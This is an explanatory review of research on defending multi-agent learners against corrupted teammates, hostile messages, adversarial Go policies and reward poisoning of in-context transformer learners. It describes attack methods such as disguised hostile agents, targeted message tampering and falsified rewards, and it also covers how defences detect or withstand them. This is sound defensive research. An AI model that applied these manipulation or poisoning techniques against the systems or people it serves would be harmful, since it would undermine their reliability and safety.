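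Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) propose a solution concept called the adversarially robust Nash equilibrium in *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*. The attacker can corrupt any k or fewer of the n agents and make them do anything. The honest agents don't know which agents are corrupted, so each needs a policy that allows for corrupted agents among the others.

A simple way to express the idea in a one-step game is to give each agent a robust value, which is the least it could earn if the attacker took over up to k other agents. At a robust equilibrium, no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. When k is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the table, when k is 1, Join has a robust value of 0 and Solo has a value of 1, so every honest agent plays Solo.

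Nika and colleagues prove that their equilibrium exists in general-sum Markov games, so the concept also covers agents whose interests partly conflict. This needed proof because Han and colleagues found that a game may have no equilibrium that holds from every starting state when each agent has an adversary that can falsify that agent's observations.

Finding an equilibrium can still be hard. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, discuss a simpler problem, in which a team with a shared goal faces a single adversary and cannot coordinate its actions. Even there, computing an exact Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in a class with no known fast general method. Not knowing which members are corrupt adds to the work. If the attacker controls one to three of ten agents,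 there are 175 possible corrupt groups.

In their 2024 paper, Nika and colleagues give two ways to compute the equilibrium. The first uses a model of the environment. They prove that it converges under standard assumptions, but present it only as a proof of concept. The second, Adversarially Robust Training, is the practical method and uses gradient descent ascent. The agents, each learning independently, repeatedly adjust their policies in small steps to raise their rewards, while simulated attackers adjust theirs to lower those rewards. In experiments, this training made agents more resilient in cooperative environments and in ones that mixed cooperation with competition.

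A robust equilibrium can lower the agents' payoffs when nobody attacks. In the table, they earn 1 each instead of 3, however unlikely an attack is. If an honest agent thought that one of the others was hostile with probability q, joining would earn it 3(1 − q) on average, provided the other honest agents all joined. This is more than it would earn from Solo whenever q is below 2/3.

### Working out who is hostile

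An agent can use such probabilities and revise them as it watches its teammates. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) build a defence on this idea in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. "Byzantine" is a computing term for failures in which a component may do anything. At the start of each episode, every agent is randomly assigned a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, which it keeps until the episode ends. The attacker chooses the hostile agent's actions. Li and colleagues assume that at most one agent is hostile.

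Suppose agent A is fighting alongside B and C. A initially gives an 80% chance that both are cooperative and a 10% chance to each of them being hostile. B then retreats, in a situation where a cooperative agent would retreat 20% of the time and a hostile one 80% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance that B would retreat in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

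| Who is hostile | Prior probability | Chance that B retreats | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 61.5% |
| B | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 30.8% |
| C | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 7.7% |

If B retreats again in a similar situation, the probability that it is hostile rises to 64%.

A uses these probabilities to choose its actions. Suppose that advancing earns 10 if B is cooperative and 0 if it is hostile, while holding back earns 6 either way. The expected reward for advancing is 9 at first, about 6.9 after B's first retreat and 3.6 after the second. A therefore advances until B has retreated twice.

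Over many steps, A also has to consider what it will believe later. Li and colleagues extend the standard equation for long-run value to include these beliefs. For each possible hostile agent, the equation takes the attack that would hurt the team most and weights the results by A's current probabilities. The value of the next state depends on the updated probabilities. With finitely many states, actions and beliefs, repeatedly applying the equation converges to the optimal value. An equilibrium also exists, but the agents may have to randomise, as the defender did in the data-filter game.

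In practice, A would not know the 20% and 80% in the example, because they depend on the other agents' policies, which A cannot see once the team is in use. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate each agent's type from A's observations, using simulated episodes in which the true types are known. The network learns to recognise hostile behaviour from the attackers in these simulations, so it may misjudge an attacker that behaves differently.

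The team and the practice attackers train together, with the attackers learning faster so that they stay close to a best response to the team's current policies. Under restrictive assumptions, this process converges to an equilibrium with probability one. Li and colleagues leave open how long convergence takes and whether it would happen without those assumptions.

### Before and after the evidence

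Li and colleagues contrast their approach with what they call ex ante robustness, in which agents keep weighing the types by their prior probabilities. Under ex interim robustness, they use the updated ones. If θ stands for a possible assignment of types, the agents maximise

- ex ante: Σ p(θ) × (value under the worst attack given θ),
- ex interim: Σ p(θ | what the agent has seen) × (value under the worst attack given θ).

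The difference is easy to see if the Join game lasts ten rounds and everyone sees the others' choices after each round. These are an honest agent's total rewards when all the honest agents follow the same policy:

| Policy | Nobody hostile | One agent always plays Solo |
|---|---|---|
| Always Join | 30 | 0 |
| Always Solo | 10 | 10 |
| Join until someone plays Solo, then play Solo | 30 | 9 |

If the chance of an attacker is 30%, always joining earns 21 points on average and always playing Solo earns 10. Joining until the first betrayal and then switching to Solo earns 23.7 on average, and if there is an attacker, it earns only one point less than always playing Solo.

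Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes on, the ex interim policy does at least as well against the worst attacker as the ex ante one. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, which requires a hostile agent to keep revealing that it is hostile. The result also sets no limit on how much the team can lose while its beliefs are still wrong.

In theory, an agent with a full memory does not need an explicit belief about who is hostile. It could choose its whole plan in advance, using only the prior probabilities, and would still pick the third policy in the table because that policy has the highest average. Giving a neural network an estimate of who is hostile may still make a good plan easier to learn in practice.

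### Attackers that train against the finished team

Li and colleagues tested their method in three environments. The first was a small matrix game by Han and colleagues that rewards matching actions in one state and different actions in another. In the second, a foraging task, four agents collected food on a 12-by-12 grid. In the third, the video game StarCraft II, four soldiers fought three opponents, so a hostile soldier reduced the fight to three against three.

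After training each team, they froze its policies and trained a new attacker to minimise the team's reward. They repeated this for each team member in five separately trained versions of the team, for a total of 20 attacks each in the foraging task and StarCraft. This is a harder test than the one Han and colleagues ran, which used adversaries from the team's own training.

The belief-based team came close to the highest reward achievable under attack in all three environments, and did as well as a version given the identities of the hostile members. Without an attacker, it matched MAPPO, a standard method for training cooperative teams.

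The StarCraft battles show how the other teams lost. In one, the attacker walked away and two teammates followed it, leaving one soldier to face three opponents. In another, the attacker advanced as if to help a team trained without beliefs. Two injured soldiers took the chance to fall back, and the opponents killed a third that had little health left. The belief-based soldiers retreated when they were weak, shielded one another and concentrated their fire.

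Li and colleagues also tested their method against agents that acted at random, agents given false observations, and attackers trained against other methods. Averaged over all these attacks, its reward was 5.81% above the baselines in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. The team of agents had never trained against false observations. Li and colleagues suggest that it coped with them because a deceived agent does harm only through its actions, and the team had learned to deal with harmful actions.

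These tests used attackers found by another learning algorithm, which may have missed stronger ones. Most of the attackers also had the same objective, to minimise the team's reward.

### Attackers with unknown aims

An attacker may instead have a goal that harms the team only as a side effect, such as sending one robot to a particular place. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) allows for this by giving each agent a type from 0 to 1. An agent of type 0 maximises the team's reward, an agent of type 1 minimises it, and an agent of any type in between maximises a reward that only it knows.

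A team cannot train against infinitely many types, so Kazari and Dán group attackers by how much damage they would do to an ordinary cooperative team that has no defence:

severity = (reward without attack − reward under this attack) / (reward without attack − reward under the worst attack).

Suppose the ordinary team earns a reward of 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one. An attack that reduces the team's reward to 60 has a severity of 40/80, or 0.5, which puts it in the second of four equal bands.

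For each band, the training algorithm looks for the attack that hurts the current team most, among those whose damage to the ordinary team stays within the band. It has to simulate both teams because the same attack affects them differently. A penalty keeps the attack within its band by growing without limit as the damage to the ordinary team approaches either edge. Kazari and Dán prove that a version of this procedure converges, but they use a faster approximation in their experiments.

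The team learns to estimate which agent is hostile and how severe its attack is. With five agents and four severity bands, there are 21 possibilities, including the one in which no agent is hostile.

Kazari and Dán judge a team by how much less it earns than a team that knew the attacker's policy from the start, averaged over the attackers it may face. They call this Bayesian regret, though it is not the same measure as a no-regret learner's regret. They prove that if a team knows which agent is hostile and plays the policy with the best worst case for band k out of K, its regret against any attack in that band is at most

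(k/K) × (reward without attack − reward under the worst attack).

In the example, the limit is 20 in the mildest band and 80 in the severest.

The ordinary team also satisfies this bound, because an attack in the mildest band can by definition reduce the team's reward by at most 20, and no team can earn more than 100. So evidence that the defence is better than none has to come from the experiments. The bound does show an advantage over a single worst-case policy, which may be far too cautious against a mild attack.

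### What Kazari and Dán measured

They ran ten attacks in each of four environments: foraging, a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, and two StarCraft battles. Four came from training their own team, one for each severity band, and three came from training rival methods. For the other three, they trained attackers that no team had faced before. All three tried to minimise the team's reward, and two also tried to look normal to their teammates, one harder than the other.

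The table gives win rates in the StarCraft battle with five agents. The last column is for a team trained against that particular attacker.

| Attack | Beliefs about severity | Beliefs, worst-case attacker only | No defence | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Openly hostile | 72% | 35% | 0% | 75% |
| Some disguise | 52% | 27% | 10% | 83% |
| More disguise | 71% | 56% | 38% | 90% |

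The first column of results is for the method by Kazari and Dán, and the second is for the earlier one by Li and colleagues. Across ten attacks and four environments, the newer method did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. Sixteen of the 40 used attacks from its own training, which gave it an advantage, but it also did better in 22 of the other 24.

The results also suggest that the earlier method trained its team against attackers that were too weak. In the five-agent battle, that team won 20% of the time against the attacker from its own training, but only 7% against the most severe attacker from the newer method's training. Kazari and Dán attribute such differences to training that gets stuck on an attack that small changes can't improve, even though much more harmful attacks exist. Searching each band separately makes this less likely.

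Removing the belief from the newer method cut its win rate against the openly hostile attacker from 72% to 33%. Training the team with the true type instead of an estimate gave a win rate of only 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the type describes how severe an attack is, not what the attacker does, so even the correct type can be of little help against an unfamiliar attack.

The paper describes its team as having almost no regret against various unseen attacks. This is fair for the openly hostile attacker in the table, where the team came within three percentage points of a team that knew its attacker, but less so for the attacker with some disguise, where the difference was 31 points. The paper also appears to test every method against the same ten attack policies, so the results don't show how the finished team would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

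### The price of caution

When no team member was hostile, the defences barely reduced performance in StarCraft, where every method Kazari and Dán tested won at least 94% of its battles. In foraging, where rewards ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 on their scale, the belief-based method by Li and colleagues earned only about 0.60, compared with about 0.73 for an ordinary team. A team trained for the worst case earned about 0.67, and the newer belief-based method earned 0.74.

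Having beliefs is therefore not enough to avoid losses from caution. Li and colleagues found no such loss in their own foraging task, which had fewer agents and food items. The results may differ because a team loses a lot when it mistakes an honest agent for a hostile one, and some tasks may offer more chances to make that mistake.

A worst-case design can also sacrifice less performance by being more selective about the failures it trains against. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2025) argues that training on random or constant failures can make teams overly cautious and inefficient. It instead adds two players to the training game. A "Switcher" decides which agent malfunctions and when, and an adversary decides what that agent then does. In one environment, the Switcher intervened mainly at intersections and at entry and exit points, where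 coordination matters most. The paper proves that the game has a unique minimax value and that learning converges under standard assumptions.

### A hostile agent that behaves well

A hostile agent can also exploit a team that relies on beliefs by imitating a cooperative agent, but this is often a poor attack. In the ten-round Join game, honest agents that switch after a betrayal earn 27 if the hostile agent joins for nine rounds and plays Solo in the tenth, but only 9 if it plays Solo from the start.

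Imitation pays off when one moment matters much more than the rest. Suppose all rewards in the last round are 50 times as large:

| Honest agents' policy | Hostile from the start | Hostile only in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Always Solo | 59 | 59 |
| Join until someone plays Solo, then play Solo | 58 | 27 |

If hostile and cooperative agents both join in the first nine rounds, the honest agents can't use Bayes' rule to tell them apart. Joining is equally likely for either type, so the probability that someone is hostile remains at its prior value. The honest agents then have to decide what to do in the last round using only that prior. A neural network trained mainly against openly hostile agents might do worse, since it could treat nine rounds of cooperation as evidence of good faith.

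Kazari and Dán prove that two attackers that do different amounts of damage to the ordinary team must also behave differently. This suggests that imitation has limits, because the team could notice the difference. But the guaranteed difference can be very small, and the team may need more observations than one episode provides to detect it.

In their experiments, more disguise made the attacker less damaging to the undefended team in the table, whose win rate rose from 0% to 10% and then 38%. The belief-based team had the most trouble with the attacker that used some disguise, which in all four environments left the largest difference between the team's result and that of a team that knew its attacker. This attacker also did more harm than the openly hostile one in three of the four environments. Apparently, a little disguise makes an attacker harder to identify, but too much prevents it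 from doing much harm.

The assumption that types don't change during an episode may leave out a worse case, in which an attacker takes over an agent partway through. The agent's earlier good behaviour was genuine, so its teammates have good reason to trust it. A worst-case policy avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on trust. In the Join game, for example, always playing Solo earns the same no matter when the attacker takes over.

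### Defending without a list of attackers

All of these methods except the simplest worst-case ones need practice attackers for many situations. In a team of ten, an attacker could control any of 1,023 possible groups of members. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that training cannot explore so many cases properly, so the practice attackers stay weak and the team remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Treating every other agent as hostile avoids the need to consider each group, but can make the team far too pessimistic.

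The paper's alternative is to train without any attackers and discourage agents from reacting too strongly to what they see. At each step, the team maximises

reward − λ × I(history; action),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much an agent's history reveals about its next action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot's teammate moves left or right equally often. If the robot always copies the teammate's last move, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it copies three times out of four and does the opposite otherwise, this falls to about 0.19 bits, and if it ignores the teammate, it is 0. With λ at 0.5, the penalties are 0.5, 0.09 and 0. The robot will keep copying its teammate only if doing so earns enough to cover the penalty.

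Exact mutual information is too hard to calculate in these tasks, so the method estimates an upper limit on it with a standard tool. The penalty only changes the reward, so designers can add it to any algorithm that trains cooperative teams.

In six StarCraft tasks and a simulated robot swarm, teams trained this way resisted worst-case attackers better than teams trained against practice attackers, and took less time to train. With a suitable λ, they did no worse when nobody attacked, and sometimes slightly better. On real robots, the method outperformed the best alternative by 14.29%. The method seems well suited to attacks that do harm by making teammates overreact, like the one in which two soldiers followed a hostile teammate out of the battle.

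The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the penalised reward is a lower bound on the sum of the team's ordinary performance and its average performance under the worst attacks. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary performance alone can satisfy the bound. In the Join game, an agent that always joins ignores its history, so it incurs no penalty and its penalised reward is 3. Its ordinary reward is also 3, so the bound holds even though its reward under attack is 0. If rewards are never negative, the bound holds for every policy, however badly the policy does under attack.

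The penalty therefore discourages agents from following a hostile teammate, but not from choosing a plan that fails unless every teammate cooperates. It can also make it harder for agents to learn from evidence, since an agent that has identified a hostile teammate must change its behaviour based on its history. A team that trains on the Join game without attackers rarely sees anyone play Solo except by mistake, so it has little reason to learn to switch after a betrayal.

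## Training against a growing collection of attackers

A team that trains against a fixed list of attackers may be unprepared for any others. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the list during training. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for games with too many policies to write down, unlike the small attack games that McMahan and colleagues could solve exactly. PSRO aims for an equilibrium of the full game between defender and attacker. If that game is zero-sum, the equilibrium also gives the defender the best value it can guarantee.

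### How the loop works

The defender and the attacker each start with a small collection of policies, often just one. Every round then has three steps, which *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) calls complete, solve and expand:

1. Complete: play every defence in the collection against every attack, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve: find an equilibrium of the game in that table. Each side's strategy may be a random mix of its policies.
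3. Expand: train a new defence against the attacker's mix and a new attack against the defender's mix, then add both to the collection.

The loop stops when neither new policy does better than the mix its side already has.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose both players start with Rock as their only strategy, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| Round | Actions in the collection | Equilibrium among them | Payoff in that equilibrium | Worst payoff in the full game | Best response to add |
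|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always Rock | 0 | −1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Always Paper | 0 | −1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | None |

In round 1, both players can only play Rock, and the best response to Rock is Paper. In round 2, they can also play Paper, which beats Rock and ties with itself, so both always play it. The best response to Paper is Scissors. In round 3, the collection contains all three actions, and both players mix them evenly. Every action earns 0 against an even mix, so neither player has a better response to add.

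The equilibrium payoff is 0 in every round, so a player that tested its strategy only against the collection would see no progress. But an opponent with the right action could win every time in the first two rounds, and the player's guaranteed payoff improves only in the last round.

If the players skipped the solve step and each responded only to the other's latest action, they would cycle from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock forever. Lanctot and colleagues treat this method, called iterated best response, as a version of PSRO that puts all the weight on the latest opponent. Another version, fictitious play, gives equal weight to all earlier opponents.

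With exact best responses, the loop is an older algorithm called double oracle, which always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player games. In the worst case it has to list every strategy, as it did here. PSRO replaces the exact response with a response learned by reinforcement learning. This is possible because an opponent playing a fixed mix of strategies is effectively part of the environment, as in the attacker's problem that McMahan and colleagues studied.

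*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that training a response needs a lot of data and may not find a good one, especially in complex tasks. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an equilibrium mix may do badly in situations that the mix never leads to. They reduce this problem by giving every policy in the collection at least a small probability. The table can also become too large with more than two players. With 20 policies each, it has 400 cells for two players and 3.2 million for five.

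### Filtering hostile messages

Xue and colleagues used PSRO to protect teams of agents that send each other messages. The attack happens after training, so it is not poisoning. The attacker takes over one agent, chosen at random, and alters the messages it sends. That agent otherwise acts normally to avoid suspicion, and its teammates don't know which agent has been taken over. The attacker learns to lower the team's reward, but is penalised for sending messages far from those the agent would have sent.

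The defence filters messages using a detector, which estimates how likely each message is to be hostile, and a reconstructor, which replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of the originals. Neither part worked well without the other. Xue and colleagues trained both in simulation, where they knew which messages the attacker had changed. They also trained the reconstructor to leave benign messages unchanged, so that false alarms would do little harm.

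They first tested a single filter against the attacker from its own training. In one task, three predators had to catch six prey on a small grid, and at least two predators had to cooperate on each catch. The attack cut the team's return by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. With the filter, the return climbed back close to its original level. In a traffic task, cars had to cross junctions without colliding:

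| Success rate | One junction | Four junctions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Attack, no filter | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| Attack and filter | 96.4% | 93.2% |

The last two results for four junctions are uncertain by seven or eight percentage points, so the apparent recovery there could be due to chance.

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter in the predator task and let the attacker train against it. The team's return fell by about 30% in the version without penalties and 20% in the version with them. They saw a similar decline in StarCraft II battles. The filter had almost undone the first attack, but it could still lose much of its value when the attacker adapted to it.

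In the PSRO version, the defender ends up with several filters and a probability of choosing each. The next table compares the team's average return with that of a team using a single filter. Higher is better, even for negative numbers.

| Task | Single filter | PSRO mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Predators, no penalty | 40.7 | 41.8 |
| Predators, penalty for failed catches | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| Traffic, one junction | −4.24 | −4.08 |
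| Traffic, four junctions | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| StarCraft II, 3bane_vs_hM | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| StarCraft II, 1o_2r_vs_4r | 16.3 | 17.7 |

The mixture did better in all six tasks, by 2% to 11%. It also did better in two larger StarCraft battles with two hostile agents that did not coordinate.

These gains are hard to compare with the losses of 20% to 30%. Judging by the drops that Xue and colleagues report, the predators' return was roughly 38 before any attack, or 30 with penalties. The single filter scored slightly more than that in this comparison, so the attacks here must have been less damaging than the attacker that trained against it. The main experiments show that the mixture was better against the attacks in the comparison. They don't include a new attacker trained against the finished mixture, so they don't show how much of an adaptive attacker's damage it would prevent.

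### Choosing the most damaging message

An attacker may do more harm if it chooses its target instead of taking over a random agent. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker that intercepts messages on their way to one agent and knows everything about that agent's network. The attacker has to decide which agent to deceive, which messages to alter and when.

The attacker calculates the sensitivity of each number in a message, meaning how strongly a small change to it would push the receiving agent towards a worse decision. It then adds up the absolute values for each message. If one message has sensitivities of 0.1 and −0.2 and another has 0.4 and 0.3, their totals are 0.3 and 0.7, so the attacker prefers the second. It selects the agent whose most sensitive messages have the highest combined total, and attacks only when this total exceeds a threshold.

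Earlier attacks of this kind tried to make the agent choose any action other than the one it would have chosen. That may do no harm, since a car can often take another route that is just as good. Standen and colleagues instead push the agent towards the action it considers worst, or weight each action by how bad the agent considers it. Targeting only the worst action does more damage if it works but may be harder.

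Their attack had the greatest impact in half of the 30 test scenarios, and it beat earlier attacks there by an average of 42%. Some teams did better under attack than without one, which suggests that they had not learned their tasks well.

Standen and colleagues did not test any defences, so their results don't show whether a message filter would stop this attack. Their method could strengthen the expand step of PSRO, because it calculates targets without a long training run. A team trained against attackers that pick their targets at random may be unprepared for an attacker that picks them carefully.

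### A collection that doesn't grow

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) adapted PSRO to a computer security game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a server, over 100 time steps. A player earns 1 point for each step it owns the resource. It loses 2 points each time it takes control and 1 point each time it checks who has control, but it doesn't otherwise see the other player's moves. Retaking the server at every step would be a bad strategy, since the defender would lose at least 1 point per step even if it always kept control.

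Flip-PSRO starts with five hand-written attackers. One takes the server every four steps, for example, and another attacks in bursts. After each round of training, the defender plays against all five, and in most versions of the method it then practises more against the ones it does worst against. In one version, the defender wins a game if it owns the server at least half the time. The main experiments never add an attacker. The method sets the probability of practising against each attacker directly from the defender's results, without solving for an equilibrium.

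Cadet and colleagues then tested the defenders on seven variants of the attackers that had different timings.

| Defender | Average reward against training attackers | Average reward against new variants |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-PSRO, aiming to own the server 50% of the time | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, aiming for 70% | 27.4 | 20.1 |
| Flip-PSRO, equal practice against all attackers | 25.8 | 27.2 |
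| Trained on one attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |

Separate specialists for each of the five training attackers averaged a reward of 40, so a single policy that handles them all loses about a fifth of that reward or more. Training against the whole collection clearly worked better on new variants than training on one attacker after another. The defender with the 70% target controlled the server longest against the training attackers, at 81% of the time, but did less well against unfamiliar timings.

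Flip-PSRO did best against new attackers whose period was a multiple of the four steps used in training. The 50% version earned 45.9 against an attacker that struck every eight steps, 29.6 against one that struck every six, and 4.2 against one that struck in bursts of six instead of three. All of these attackers followed fixed timetables or simple rules, and none learned from the defender's behaviour.

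Cadet and colleagues also tried adding earlier versions of the defender to the collection as opponents. This lowered the defender's reward against the hand-written attackers, and when two trained versions played each other, they reached a stalemate. The researchers did not fully study games in which both sides learn, or whether the method converges to an equilibrium, and left both to later work. Their main results therefore show that training against varied attackers helps the defender against similar ones, but don't show that it can withstand an attacker trained to beat it.

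### Go programs under attack

Researchers have done that harder test in the board game Go. The attackers exploit the program during play, using only legal moves, and do not poison its rewards or training data. The experiments still matter for equilibrium-based defences because Go is a favourable case for them. It is a two-player zero-sum game with exact rules, and the programs play far better than people. If the game has no draws, a program at equilibrium that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. An attacker that wins more than half therefore shows that the program is not at equilibrium.

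*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches before each move. The attacker could test how the network responded to any position but could not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million.

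In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack, then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Win rate of old attackers | Win rate of new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions | 0% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% with enough search | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
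| A different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The program stopped losing to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues found another attacker that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It used a completely different method, getting KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating board positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developer added examples of this attack and a newer cyclic one to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker in the first row of the table against the May 2024 version. Training this attacker, including the earlier versions it grew out of, used 9% as much computing power as training KataGo.

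The second defence is closer to PSRO. In each of nine rounds, the program trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved program. To preserve its general skill, the program played only 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but not the last one, which trained after the program had finished. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker from an earlier starting point. This attacker used 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

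The defended program also became weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. This is another sign that the defended program was not near equilibrium, since an equilibrium player would win at least half of those games.

This training did not solve for the best mix of earlier policies, as PSRO does, so the results don't show that PSRO would fail. Tseng and colleagues suggest it as one possible next step. But randomising among the defender versions already trained would not have helped much, because the last attacker could beat all of them. The defender would have needed new policies, and finding attacks to train them against took a lot of computing power. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences.

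For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Adapting the old attacker to the new program took about three quarters as much computing power as training the program.

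In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues reported better results for a network that alternates between the two types of layer. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% for this network, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network trained on the same million human games. Ju and colleagues did not report training a new attacker against their network, and the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues tested had also done well against the original attacker.

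### Equilibrium among the strategies found

An equilibrium of the table that PSRO builds is an equilibrium only among the policies in it. Suppose D is the defender's mix and A is the attacker's. If u is the defender's payoff in a zero-sum game, then

min over all attacks of u(D, attack) ≤ value of the full game ≤ max over all defences of u(defence, A).

The left-hand side is the guaranteed value of D. In round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, when both players always play Paper, the two limits are −1 and 1, so the strategies could be far from equilibrium. In round 3, both limits are 0, which proves that the players have found an equilibrium. A loop with exact best responses can therefore measure how far its strategies could be from equilibrium.

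A trained attacker gives only an upper bound on the guaranteed value of D. If the defender earns 0.3 against it, that value is at most 0.3, but it could be lower because another attacker might do more damage. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the attacker's training got stuck or stopped too soon.

This happened several times in the Go experiments. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did relatively poorly against the version of the program it was training to beat. The final attacker later beat all three versions, which might have looked robust if tested only against the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those attackers had got stuck. Similarly, the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had levelled off. The final attacker won 59% at 4,096 visits, where the program would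 have seemed safe if tested only against the earlier one.

A failed search should reassure the defender more if such searches usually find the weaknesses that exist, but defenders rarely know how often they do. Suppose 90% of defended programs have a serious weakness, and a search finds it half the time. After one failed search, the probability that the program has a serious weakness is still 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If the search would have found the weakness 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 31%.

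Training also gives a successful attacker little incentive to find other weaknesses. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the Go experiments, KataGo's developer argued that each attacker probably finds one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and misses many others. Rings of stones can differ in size, the space inside them, which nearby groups are in danger, and many other ways. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of position. A person who understands the danger can usually handle all the variants that Tseng and colleagues found, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is lost. KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning this general rule.

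Searching for poisoning attacks would take even more computation. An attacker can test an attack on a finished policy just by playing against it, but to test a poisoning attack, it has to let the learner train on the altered rewards or data and then see what the learner does. If an attacker needed 10,000 trials to learn a good response, a single expand step would require 10,000 training runs. Designers could use shorter runs or smaller learners, but an attack that fails on these might still work on the real learner.

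## Models that learn from context, feedback or memory an attacker can alter

Some transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn a new task without changing their weights, using a record of actions and rewards in their input (the context). An attacker can poison such a learner by falsifying those rewards. Testing this attack takes much less computation than testing one on a learner whose weights are still changing, because each trial takes one episode of play instead of a whole training run.

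In *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained a model and its attackers together. They started from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. The transformer takes a record of play in an unfamiliar task and predicts the best action.

### Training a model and its attackers together

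At each step, the attacker has a fixed chance (10%, 20% or 40% in the tests) of replacing the reward the model receives. It knows the true reward and tries to keep the model's total true reward low. It also incurs a penalty if its changes exceed a budget. The budget limits how far it can shift the rewards for the actions, but not how often.

Sasnauskas and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium between one model that plays many tasks and a separate attacker for each task. While the attackers stay within budget, the game is zero-sum, so the model's equilibrium strategy would also have the best guaranteed value. To approximate it, they repeat three steps:

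1. The model plays 200 practice tasks while the attackers falsify some of the rewards.
2. Each attacker adjusts its changes to lower the model's true reward.
3. The model trains to predict the best action from the falsified record. The designers supply the correct answer.

They don't prove that this process converges, and step 3 doesn't quite match the game. Suppose the record fits two tasks equally well. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. In the second, those two rewards are swapped. Action C gives 0.9 in both. C has the best guaranteed reward, but it isn't the best action in either task, so a model that has learned to predict the best action picks A or B and gets an average reward of 0.5.

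Recovery from this kind of attack is possible because fewer than half the rewards are false. Suppose two actions pay 0.8 and 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the attacker subtracts 1 from the better action's reward 40% of the time. That action's average falls to 0.4, so a learner that compares averages prefers the worse action. A standard robust method, which discards the highest and lowest 40% of an action's rewards, estimates about 0.5 for the better action, still below 0.6. But 60% of that action's rewards cluster around 0.8 and 40% around −0.2, so a learner that knows most rewards are genuine can use the larger cluster to estimate the action's average.

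### Regret under different attackers

The main tests used tasks with one state and five actions, each with an average reward between 0 and 1. Each task lasted 500 steps, and the budget was 3. Choosing actions at random would give a regret of about 167. The table shows average regret when attackers could falsify 40% of the rewards.

| Learner | No attack | Random attack | Attackers trained against this type of learner |
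|---|---|---|---|
| Model with adversarial training | 13.0 | 45.4 | 24.2 |
| Model without it | 11.5 | 27.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 19.1 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 16.2 | 92.5 |
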